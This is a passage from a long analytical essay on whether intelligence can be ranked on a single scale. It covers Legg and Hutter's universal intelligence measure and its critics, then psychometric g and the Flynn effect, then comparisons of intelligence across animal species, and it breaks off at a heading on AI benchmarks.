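The choice of reference machine can substantially change an environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's measure, although they describe complexity as nearly independent of that choice. One universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length, so switching machines adds at most a constant number of bits to any environment's complexity, K. But the weight is 2^−K, so adding 10 bits divides it by 1,024. A new machine may also lengthen the programs for some environments while shortening others, which changes the environments' relative weights.

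Suppose two agents, *a* and *b*, perform differently in only two environments. Agent *a* earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and *b* earns 0.3 and 0.8. The table gives the part of each agent's score that comes from these environments.

| Complexity of the two environments | Agent *a* | Agent *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 5 bits | 0.231 | 0.100 |
| 5 bits and 2 bits | 0.078 | 0.209 |

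Each agent leads by 0.6 in the environment that suits it, so the agent suited to the environment with the shorter program ranks higher. Changing the length of each program by three bits is enough to reverse the order.

Leike and Hutter found almost no limit to how far such reversals can go. Suppose that AIXI, built with one reference machine, begins by moving left. They define an environment in which moving left first leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first move leads to a reward of 1 forever. They then choose a second reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Measured on the second machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.999. Every other environment still counts, but with a thousandth of its former weight, equivalent to making its program about ten bits longer.

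Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable policy, even doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score on some machine. Such a machine assigns most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no further reward once it deviates. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Prediction is much less sensitive than action to the choice of machine. A system that only predicts a sequence sees the next item whatever it predicted, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. But an agent that expects a disaster if it moves left may never move left and never learn that it was wrong.

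The best defence of the measure is that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines used in two of their main theorems are unnatural. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that the ranking can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems if the machines were simple. They also found that the choice among natural machines barely changed the order of their simple agents.

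It is hard to say which machines are natural. Requiring a short interpreter between any candidate and a standard machine would still leave somebody to choose the standard. Short interpreters don't guarantee agreement either, since in the example above about ten bits were enough to put AIXI near the bottom. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid this choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another. It failed because no stable set of weights exists.

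By D'Ambrosio and Hedden's standard, *a* is determinately more intelligent than *b* if *a* scores higher than *b* on every admissible machine. A random agent may well rank below a good learner on every machine that anyone would seriously propose. But the formula still requires a judgement about which weights are admissible, the kind of judgement it was meant to replace.

### Dominance when every task counts

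Dominance needs no weights, but it ranks no policy above another when the list of tasks includes every computable environment. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is then Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it. This is true even of a policy that ignores everything it sees.

The proof assumes that *b* gets more reward than *a* in some environment. The two agents must then act differently after some history. We can construct another environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action matches *a*'s, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable because its program needs to contain only a finite history and one action, and *a* gets more reward than *b* in it. So *b* doesn't dominate *a*, and the same argument works for any pair.

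This theorem makes the choice of machine matter even more. For any two agents that earn different rewards in some environment, there is one environment in which the first earns more and another in which the second does. Each agent ranks first under a machine that gives nearly all the weight to the environment where it earns more. If every universal machine is allowed, no such pair has a fixed order.

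The environments that break dominance reward luck. Legg and Hutter describe a similar case in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins each of the first twelve notes, but saying yes to the thirteenth gets the person shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no to the thirteenth and survive, but yes was still the intelligent answer on the evidence.

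I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine avoids this problem because it covers only human intellectual activities, which don't include guessing at random which action a hidden rule will punish. One agent can dominate another across such a list of activities, but this is because the list excludes the environments where the other would do better. Even a ranking without weights therefore depends on a decision about which tasks count.

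### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem is about search algorithms, which try one option after another to find a good one. They showed that every search algorithm performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weights. Equal weights might seem more neutral than Occam's razor, but they give no ranking of these algorithms.

For example, suppose three closed boxes each may or may not contain a coin, which gives eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens the boxes from left to right, another from right to left, and a third looks in one box before deciding where to look next. If all eight arrangements are equally likely, each searcher has a six-in-eight chance of finding a coin within two openings. A searcher trying to avoid coins has the same chance of finding one. The contents of one box provide no information about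 the others, so no strategy can improve the odds.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible problems, that all are equally likely, and that only the number of different options tried matters, not the time spent thinking. The assumption that all problems are equally likely is the least realistic. Suppose a box contains a coin only if every box to its right does too. Only four arrangements remain, including one with no coins. The searcher who starts on the right finds a coin at once in three of them, and the one who starts on the left does so in only one.

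Weighting all possible problems equally amounts to assuming a world with almost no structure. Short programs are so scarce that fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be compressed by more than ten bits. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over problems with no pattern to find. People and machines face problems in which nearby places have similar weather and tomorrow resembles today, and some strategies work better than others on such problems.

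Critics have used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. They are right, but where the theorem applies, equal weights make all agents tie, so any difference in rank comes from the unequal weights. Those weights need a justification. The world has structure, but that doesn't establish that 2^(−K) describes it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

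The weights also favour tasks that few people care about. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, notes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex. An environment that includes a market, a kitchen or a conversation with a child would presumably need a program far longer than 100 bits, so an agent could excel at all three and barely raise its Legg-Hutter score.

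### Environments as voters

Alexander proposes comparing agents without adding up their rewards. He treats each environment as a voter that prefers whichever agent earns more in it, however small the margin. Measuring intelligence then becomes the voting problem covered by Arrow's theorem. If there are finitely many environments, any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions lets a single environment decide every comparison.

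The reward an agent earns in a single environment is a poor measure of its intelligence. Alexander proves that for every agent and every deterministic environment, there is another agent that ignores everything it observes and earns the same reward by repeating the first agent's actions from memory, like a student who has memorised the answers to one exam.

The Legg-Hutter measure escapes Arrow's theorem because it uses amounts of reward as well as orders. This requires the assumption that a reward of 0.1 means the same in every environment. Alexander uses only the orders and escapes because he has infinitely many voters. With infinitely many, as Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972, there are rules that satisfy the conditions without a dictator. Each corresponds to an ultrafilter, a way of deciding which sets of environments are large enough to win:

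- The empty set loses.
- Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
- The overlap of two winning sets wins.
- Of any set and its complement, one wins.

The overlap condition keeps the ranking transitive. If X beats Y on a winning set of environments and Y beats Z on a winning set, then X beats Z wherever the two sets overlap, and the overlap is also a winning set. Majority voting does not guarantee transitivity. With three environments, X can beat Y in two, Y can beat Z in two, and Z can beat X in two. The conditions also imply that a finite electorate has a dictator, a single environment that decides every comparison. Whenever a winning set is split in two, one part is also a winning set, so repeated splitting eventually leaves a single environment.

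Alexander's method puts all his agents in one transitive order, but the result is hardly a usable ranking of minds. Logicians have proved that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, and also that nobody can give an explicit example of one. No finite set of environments can affect the order that such an ultrafilter produces, so the order would stay the same whatever the results of the finitely many tests that people can run.

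The order can also rank a team no higher than one of its members. Suppose that X earns full marks in every odd-numbered environment and nothing in the others, while Y does the reverse. A team that can tell which kind of environment it is in, and lets the right member act, earns full marks everywhere. But either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered environments form a winning set, and the team does exactly as well there as the member who is good at them, so the team ties with that member. The team's higher marks in the other half of the environments don't affect the ranking.

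Different ultrafilters or lists of environments can also rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Alexander accepts this and suggests that each may measure a different type of intelligence. His method therefore produces many scales, and choosing one raises the same problem as choosing a reference machine.

### Whether real numbers are enough

Legg and Hutter complained that critics who thought their project was obviously flawed could never explain why, although one of the pair had chased a critic down the street to ask. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, offers an explanation that concerns the numbers themselves:

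1. There may be an endless series of machines, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, and another machine that is significantly more intelligent than all of them.
2. An accurate score would represent every significant difference by at least some fixed amount, say one point.
3. The scores in the series would then rise by at least a point at each step and eventually pass any real number, including the score of the machine that is supposed to be above them all.
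4. So no real-valued score can be accurate.

Computer science has structures like this. Algorithms whose running times grow as *n*, *n*², *n*³ and so on form an endless series, and an algorithm whose running time grows as 2ⁿ is slower than all of them once *n* is large enough. Alexander calls it only "plausible" that the intelligence of machines has the same structure.

Even if it does, Alexander's argument against real numbers casts doubt on the distances between scores but not on their order. Scores of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with 1 for the machine above the series, rank every machine correctly, although equally impressive improvements add less and less to the score. The increases in Legg-Hutter scores would have to shrink like this because no score can exceed 1. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander instead proposed using ordinals,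 numbers that continue beyond the infinite series 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. An agent would be scored by the ordinals it could describe if it had forever to do so. Ordinals also form a total order, so his criticism of real numbers is compatible with a single ranking. The criticism also matters only for endless series, since real numbers are enough to rank any finite collection of actual systems.

### The measure as a continuum

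Genewein and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes Legg and Hutter, use the measure to describe what might come after human-level AI. They place three kinds of system on what they call a continuum of intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AIXI is the theoretical endpoint. Because they treat intelligence as continuous, they don't think they need exact thresholds between the stages.

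They add that their use of the score is "not literal" and serves to give the discussion a formal grounding. The score provides less grounding than the word "continuum" suggests. They define AGI and ASI by comparing a system's performance with people's on tasks that people care about, which doesn't require a Legg-Hutter score. Placing AIXI at the end of the continuum does require that score, which is based on a different set of tasks.

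Genewein and colleagues recognise this mismatch. They suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of current and future human interest, but say that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. The score that keeps those guarantees therefore gives little weight to human concerns. A softer option is to change the reference machine so that relevant environments count for more. They note that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant, but that it may matter in practice.

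Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it shouldn't be compared with a trained language model. A fair comparison would be between AIXI and the method that trained the model, or between the model and an AIXI that has seen the same data. Rankings of intelligence often ignore this difference and place newborns, educated adults and finished software on one scale. Genewein and colleagues expect the score to rise smoothly with computing power if the algorithms are ideal, though the abilities of real systems may remain uneven by human standards.

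### Conditions, levels and densities

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines general intelligence only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. He calls claims that leave these out "not false but undefined". He also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a system lose its AGI status.

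This second result does only limited damage to rankings, because an average of scores between 0 and 1 can't move by more than 0.01 when one per cent of the task mix changes. Suppose AGI requires success on 95 per cent of tasks and a system succeeds on 95.5 per cent. If tasks that it fails replace one per cent of the mix, its success rate falls to about 94.5 per cent and it no longer counts as AGI, although its performance has hardly changed. Small changes in the tasks can therefore overturn a label, or the order of two nearly equal systems, but not a large lead.

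In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) gives each system a list of scores, one for each family of tasks, such as planning or tool use. The score for a family is the system's worst result on any set of tests in it. A system reaches a level only if it passes that level's threshold in every family. Chojecki allows people to combine the scores into one number but treats the list as primary.

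The levels still produce a ranking, but it depends on where the thresholds are. In the earlier table, A scored 90, 40 and 50 and B scored 60, 70 and 55. Only B reaches a level that requires 50 on every task, and only A reaches one that requires 80, 40 and 50. An examiner can therefore choose thresholds to suit a favourite, as with weights. Thresholds can't put a system above one that dominates it, but they may put both on the same level. Chojecki's top level, which he labels AGI, also requires sustained self-improvement. On a plain reading, a system that had mastered every task and had nothing left to improve would not qualify.

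In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) again assigns a single number to any physical system. This "intelligence density" is log N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length of its description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A program that multiplies by rule can handle ever longer numbers without getting longer itself, so its density grows without limit. Choi says such a system knows multiplication, whereas the table has only memorised it.

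Density is an appealing test for telling rules from memorised answers, but it produces odd rankings. A single logic gate, with two outputs and a description of about 4 bits, has a density of 0.25 and ranks far above the multiplication table. Choi himself puts more weight on how density changes as the domain grows than on its value, and says that density is always relative to a domain and a level of description.

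Choi's measure also conflicts with Legg and Hutter's over whether efficiency is part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human, and say that nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Choi's measure would rank the rat higher if its smaller brain took fewer bits to describe.

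## Evidence from tests of people and other animals

A formula can't rank anyone until someone decides how much weight to give each task. Psychologists began with people's scores instead and asked whether those who do well at one task tend to do well at others. If they do, the choice of weights matters less, because most choices will put people in much the same order.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

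In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, reported tests of the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire. They came to his house one at a time and judged which of two tones was higher, which of two cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. Three people separately graded the children's intelligence. All nine correlations between the senses and the grades were positive, with an average of 0.38. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relation.)

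Spearman also studied boys at a preparatory school for Harrow. The table gives his correlations for 22 of them who took music lessons.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

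Every correlation in the table is positive, and the correlations shrink fairly steadily towards the right and the bottom. A single shared ability would produce this pattern. If each subject depends on that ability to some degree, called its loading, and otherwise only on factors specific to that subject, then the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings. French should therefore correlate more strongly than English with any third subject, always by the same ratio. The ratio is 1.06 for classics, 1.05 for mathematics, 1.12 for music and 1.20 for pitch, which is close to constant given how few boys were tested.

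Spearman also tried to correct for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. After his correction, what the intelligence grades had in common correlated almost perfectly with what the sensory tests had in common. One estimate was 1.01, although no correlation can exceed 1. He concluded that every branch of intellectual activity draws on one common function. But he was making large corrections to data from small samples. Among 36 younger village children, for example, correcting for error and age changed the correlation between intelligence and pitch discrimination from −0.25 to +0.41. Spearman himself wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted his conclusion.

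Hundreds of studies have found positive correlations among mental tests, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, describe it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. But a single factor doesn't fully explain the correlations. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for instance, correlate more closely with each other than either does with mentally rotating shapes. Most psychologists now use a hierarchy, with narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones above them and a general factor, called *g*, at the top.

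### How much one number captures

To extract a general factor, a psychologist first expresses each test score as a distance from the average, in standard deviations, so that all the tests have the same spread. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. This sum, the first principal component, is the simplest version of *g*. More elaborate methods separate what the tests share from what is specific to each one.

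If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. For ten tests with correlations of 0.4, that is 46 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same method to AI models, reports that the usual figure for people is 40 to 60 per cent. Kovacs and Conway stress that, mathematically, there must be a general factor (*g*) whenever all the correlations are positive. Extracting *g* therefore adds no evidence beyond the correlations.

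Each set of tests could still have had its own general factor. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues checked this in *Just one g* (2004) with 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart and their relatives and spouses. Each person took three batteries by different designers, with 42 tests ranging from defining words to tracing a path through a grid of dots. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately, and the three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) describes a replication with five batteries.

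These correlations are between estimated factors, from which the model has removed whatever is peculiar to each test. People's actual scores on two batteries agree less closely. The batteries' designers also had similar ideas about what belongs in an intelligence test. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they considered it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. Their result shows that psychologists who choose tests in the usual way arrive at the same factor, but it can't show whether that way of choosing tests is right.

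Within that range of tests, the positive manifold largely answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about arbitrary weights. Johnson and colleagues cite Samuel Wilks's 1938 theorem that if many tests all correlate positively, any two sums of them with positive weights correlate almost perfectly. Suppose only ten tests all correlate at 0.4, and one examiner weights them equally while another gives half the total weight to a single test. The overall scores still correlate at 0.90, and if they follow a bell curve, the examiners rank about one pair of people in seven in opposite orders. If the ten tests were unrelated, the correlation would be only 0.60, and the examiners would disagree on the order of three pairs in ten.

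Even so, one person rarely dominates another by scoring higher on all ten tests. If *g* accounts for half the variance in each test and the rest is independent from test to test, a person one standard deviation (15 IQ points) higher in *g* beats the other on any given test about 76 per cent of the time, but on all ten only 6 per cent of the time. With a gap of 30 points, the chance of winning all ten is 44 per cent. Johnson and colleagues write that what *g* leaves out is not just noise, since tests can measure it reliably too.

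### What might lie behind the factor

Spearman explained *g* as a kind of mental energy. Others have since attributed it to faster processing or more efficient nerve transmission. All these views hold that people differ in one underlying quantity that affects their performance on every test. Krakauer calls this quantity psychological *g*, to distinguish it from psychometric *g*, the statistical summary of test scores. At least three theories accept psychometric *g* without assuming that psychological *g* exists.

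Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise from many independent processes. He supposed that the mind contains a large pool of elementary "bonds" and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If every test uses half the pool, any two tests share about half their bonds, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. People in this model differ in how many good bonds they have, and there is no general ability. McFarland, in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, used computer simulations to test a similar idea, that several independent abilities can together make scores on all the tests correlate positively.

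van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed that abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A better short-term memory helps a child learn strategies, for example, and better strategies make her memory more efficient. They call this mutualism and borrow the mathematics from ecology, where the health of a lake's fish, plants and water may rise and fall together without any single "lake factor". Each ability *x* grows according to

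dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where *a* is its speed of growth, *K* is the level it would reach alone, and *M* is how much each other ability helps it. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, that is, when an ability has reached its own limit plus the help it gets from the rest.

They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew every person's limits independently. With no help between abilities, the scores were uncorrelated. When they set every *M* to 0.05, the scores correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well. This happens because each ability ends up at (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits)/1.05, so all of a person's scores depend partly on the same sum. Two simulated people can have equal *g* for different reasons, one because of an excellent memory and the other because of a gift for language.

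Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory resembles Thomson's but is more specific about what overlaps. Tests of every kind require executive processes, such as holding a rule in mind and ignoring distractions, whereas spatial or verbal processes matter only for some tests. The theory predicts that *g* will be closest to fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without using acquired knowledge, because such problems demand the most executive control. The two are in fact hard to tell apart statistically. Kovacs and Conway (2019) add that fluid reasoning is the broad ability that best predicts the others. In experiments on "goal neglect", people had to read letters from one of two streams on a screen and switch streams at a signal. Almost everyone with a fluid IQ below 85 failed to switch, although they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards.

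Correlations alone can't decide between these theories and a single cause, since both can fit the same data equally well. Brain injuries provide other evidence. An injury can ruin a person's spatial ability and spare her verbal ability, which is hard to explain if both depend on one general ability. Such injuries also count against Thomson's original model, in which damage should weaken all abilities together. Defenders of *g* can reply that the injury affected only a specific ability lower in the hierarchy. Arthur Jensen, one of the best known of them, thought *g* reflected something like the speed of all mental operations and was not itself a mental process. But the brain properties measured as candidates for this explain too little of the variance in *g*. The integrity of the brain's white matter, for instance, accounts for about 10 per cent.

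Evidence from children's development is mixed. Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren on three occasions and concluded that associative learning and fluid intelligence reinforce each other, as mutualism predicts. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* disputes that the data show this, based on simulated reanalyses. *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026) reports that *g* describes differences between children well but does not organise how each child changes. One ability's influence on another also varied with age, so a mutualism model with fixed values of *M* would be too simple as well.

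The disagreement has little effect on rankings of people. Cities can be ranked by temperature, which exists whether or not anyone measures it, or by a cost-of-living index, which only summarizes prices. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to process overlap theory, proposes that the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among mental tests, might be only a summary index biologically and still reflect a single trait psychologically.

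The explanation for *g* matters a great deal for rankings that go beyond people. If *g* were a quantity like processing speed, an octopus or a machine could have more or less of it than we do. If *g* instead summarises how human abilities vary together, a system with different parts need not have a place on the scale. Kovacs and Conway illustrate the second view with the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have cognitive abilities but not *g*, because *g* exists only where people differ.

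### Whether intelligence is a quantity

None of this shows that intelligence is a quantity. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) argued that a science of quantities has a scientific task, which is to show that an attribute is quantitative, and an instrumental task, which is to build procedures that estimate its magnitude. He said psychologists had skipped the scientific task. They could do so because they had adopted a definition of measurement from the psychologist S. S. Stevens that requires only assigning numbers according to a rule.

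Lengths pass Michell's test because they add up. Two rods laid end to end, for example, can be as long as a third. Nobody can combine two intellects in this way. The IQ scale doesn't solve the problem, because test publishers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and usually space the scores to form a bell curve. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are therefore equal by the publishers' choice.

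Psychometricians reply that their models can be used to test the assumption. In the Rasch model, each person has an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is θ − *b*. If one question is a unit easier than another, the odds of solving it are 2.72 times as high for everybody. The model would be wrong if weak solvers found question A easier than question B while strong solvers found B easier, and researchers can check for this. Psychometricians add that every science tests its hypotheses in combination with other assumptions, so psychology is no worse off than physics in this respect.

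The reply answers the charge that psychologists never test anything, but it doesn't fully establish that the scale has equal steps. The same test answers fit the model just as well if ability is recorded as e^θ instead of θ, and the odds of a correct answer as the ratio of ability to difficulty. Steps that were equal on the θ scale then grow larger towards the top, though people stay in the same order. Tests can therefore support a ranking of people much better than they can support Bostrom's claim about the gap between a village idiot and Einstein.

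### Comparing one generation with another

A factor that accounts for differences within a group doesn't justify comparisons between groups. If a school in Leeds and a school in Lyon gave their pupils the same English vocabulary test, the pupils with higher scores in each school might well be the better learners, and the scores might correlate with everything else the teachers measure. But the gap between the schools would mostly reflect which language the pupils speak at home.

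Psychologists call their formal condition for comparing groups measurement invariance. Suppose a person's expected score on a subtest equals a baseline plus the subtest's loading times the person's ability. The baseline and loading must be the same in both groups, so that people of equal ability have equal expected scores regardless of group. If the condition holds and one group has more ability, its lead on each subtest will be proportional to that subtest's loading. The condition fails in the vocabulary example because the pupils in Lyon have a lower baseline.

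The best-known case is the Flynn effect, named after the researcher James Flynn, in which average IQ scores within the same countries rose from one generation to the next through most of the twentieth century. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025) put the average gain at about three points a decade in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*. At that rate, average people of a century ago would score about 70 on today's norms, a level at which psychologists start to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes that half the people of that time were that limited. The effect may also have inflated the scores of Johnson and colleagues' volunteers, who averaged an IQ of 118.5, because they took the test between 1979 and 2000 but were scored on norms set in 1955.

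The gains also varied between tests. Kovacs and Conway put them at up to 15 points a generation on tests of fluid reasoning, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. Oberleiter and colleagues cite a smaller difference, with average gains of three to four points a decade for fluid intelligence and two for acquired knowledge. Several studies have found that gains tend to be larger on tests with lower *g* loadings, the opposite of what a general rise in *g* would produce.

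Beaujean (2014) explains that comparing raw scores across generations assumes the test measures the same thing in the same way each time. Questions can become easier or harder without any change in ability, for example because schools start teaching similar puzzles. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues examined five intelligence tests and found that increases in the underlying factors could not fully explain the gains in scores, and that part of the change was in how the tests worked.

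More recent trends are even harder to express as one number. Scores have stagnated or fallen in Denmark, Finland and some other countries. Oberleiter and colleagues examined 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers who took aptitude tests between 1992 and 2016. Scores for verbal fluency rose by about 3 points a decade, while scores for verbal analogies fell by about as much. An earlier study of the general Austrian population had found that the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others, weakened by up to 7 per cent as people's abilities became more specialised. The pilots and controllers showed no such change, but they were a small and highly selected group. If specialisation continues in the wider population, a single score will describe each new generation a little less well.

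### The ladder of nature in psychology

Comparing intelligence across species is harder than comparing generations of Austrians, who share a language and can take the same written tests, but psychologists did it for much of the twentieth century. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized the practice in *Scala Naturae* (1969). They argued that comparative psychologists ranked fish, rats, cats and monkeys below humans and treated differences in learning as stages in the evolution of intelligence. But monkeys did not descend from cats, nor cats from rats. All are living animals on separate branches of the evolutionary tree, so a trend from one to the next need not trace any history. Researchers studying how human intelligence evolved have to choose species whose relationships bear on the question.

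Their argument shows that the ladder doesn't record ancestry. Like Kelly's point about equally evolved cockroaches, it leaves open whether animals can be ranked by performance. The psychologist Euan Macphail later questioned the performance rankings themselves. In the 1980s, after reviewing decades of learning experiments, he proposed the null hypothesis that all vertebrates except humans are equally intelligent. He thought humans stood apart because of language.

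Macphail's argument relied on what he called contextual variables. A goldfish may learn more slowly than a rat because it is less hungry, sees the signals less clearly or finds the response more awkward. Until an experimenter has ruled out such explanations, the difference in scores is not evidence of a difference in intelligence. This is a more severe form of the measurement invariance problem. Most researchers have not accepted Macphail's hypothesis, but it is difficult to refute because a sceptic can always suggest another contextual variable. The hypothesis is also a ranking, since it places humans on one level and all other vertebrates together on a lower one.

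### Comparing species on the same tasks

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks covered learning from others, communication and understanding what others intend. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees succeeded on about 68 per cent of trials and the orangutans on 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children succeeded on about 74 per cent, the chimpanzees on 36 per cent and the orangutans on 33 per cent.

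On these averages the three groups can be ordered by dominance, with children first and orangutans last. But if the children had only had more general intelligence, they should have led in both domains, and they led only in the social one. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social skills, which let children absorb the knowledge of their culture. Critics such as the primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that the conditions were unequal. A human experimenter tested everyone, so only the children faced a member of their own species, and captive apes grow up in surroundings unlike a family home. This objection applies most strongly to the social tasks, where the gap was largest.

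Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species, including apes, monkeys, lemurs, dogs, elephants and birds, on two problems of self-control. In the first, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, then saw the experimenter move it to another and had to resist searching the old place. In the second, food lay inside a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to an open end instead of reaching straight for it. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume predicted scores better than brain size relative to the body. Among primates, species with more varied diets also scored higher, but species with larger social groups did not.

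A later study of the crow family weakened this apparent support for ranking animals by brain size. Can Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to three species in the family. Ravens succeeded on every trial, matching the great apes, although a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Bird brains pack in neurons much more densely, which may be why volume is a poor guide across such distantly related groups. Two self-control tasks also don't measure all of intelligence, so a raven that ties with a chimpanzee on the cylinder task could still be better or worse at many other things.

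Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) avoided having to design a fair test by collecting published reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food. After correcting for how intensively scientists had studied each species, they found that species with high scores on one measure tended to have high scores on the others, and one component accounted for about 65 per cent of the variance. Scores on this component also correlated with brain volume and with how well captive animals did in learning experiments. High scores evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes, so the ranking doesn't follow a single line of descent.

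The method relies on published reports, and scientists who expect cleverness from chimpanzees may notice and publish it more readily. Adjusting for how often scientists study each species doesn't correct this bias. But the results agree with experiments on captive animals, so the bias is unlikely to explain the whole factor. The five behaviours also overlap, since an ape that invents a tool to dig out termites can count towards three of them.

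### Differences between animals of one species

A factor across species differs from human *g*, which describes differences between members of one species, and either can exist without the other. Herrmann and colleagues (2010) found no single general factor in the individual scores of either the chimpanzees or the children, even though their test battery had clearly separated the species.

Other researchers have found something closer to *g*. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) trained 56 mice on five learning tasks and found that one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance in their performance. Zsófia Bognár, Enikő Kubinyi and colleagues (2024) tested 129 family dogs on seven tasks and found two groups of abilities, problem-solving and learning, linked by a general factor. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) tested 99 captive chimpanzees and estimated that genetic differences account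 for about half the variation in a general score.

The percentages overstate how similar animals are to people. By the formula given earlier, five uncorrelated tests yield a first component of 20 per cent, and correlations of only about 0.2 are enough to produce the figure for mice. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) therefore examined the correlations directly. They combined 555 correlations from studies of non-human animals and found an average of 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they judged relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

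These correlations may be weak partly because the tests are unreliable. A bird gets a few trials at a puzzle on one morning, when it may be frightened or full. If a repeat of each test correlated with the original at only 0.4, Spearman's correction for unreliability would raise an observed correlation of 0.185 to about 0.46, which is within the human range. Animal researchers often lack the repeated tests needed for this correction.

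At face value, an average of 0.185 means that the choice of weights matters more for animals than for people. In the earlier example, where a second examiner gives half the weight to one of ten tests, about one pair of animals in five would change order, compared with one pair of people in seven. About four pairs of animals in five would keep their order, which is still enough for a rough ranking of the dogs in a kennel.

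Tests rank people more usefully than they rank species, provided that the people belong to one population, take similar tests and grew up at about the same time. Ranking species is riskier because researchers have to choose the tasks as well as how much weight to give each one, and they can rarely show that a task makes the same demands on a raven using its beak as on a chimpanzee using its hands. Species rankings are most credible among close relatives, and where experiments and field reports agree, as they broadly do for primates. No existing set of tests can settle whether ravens or chimpanzees rank higher.

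## Evidence from AI benchmark scores

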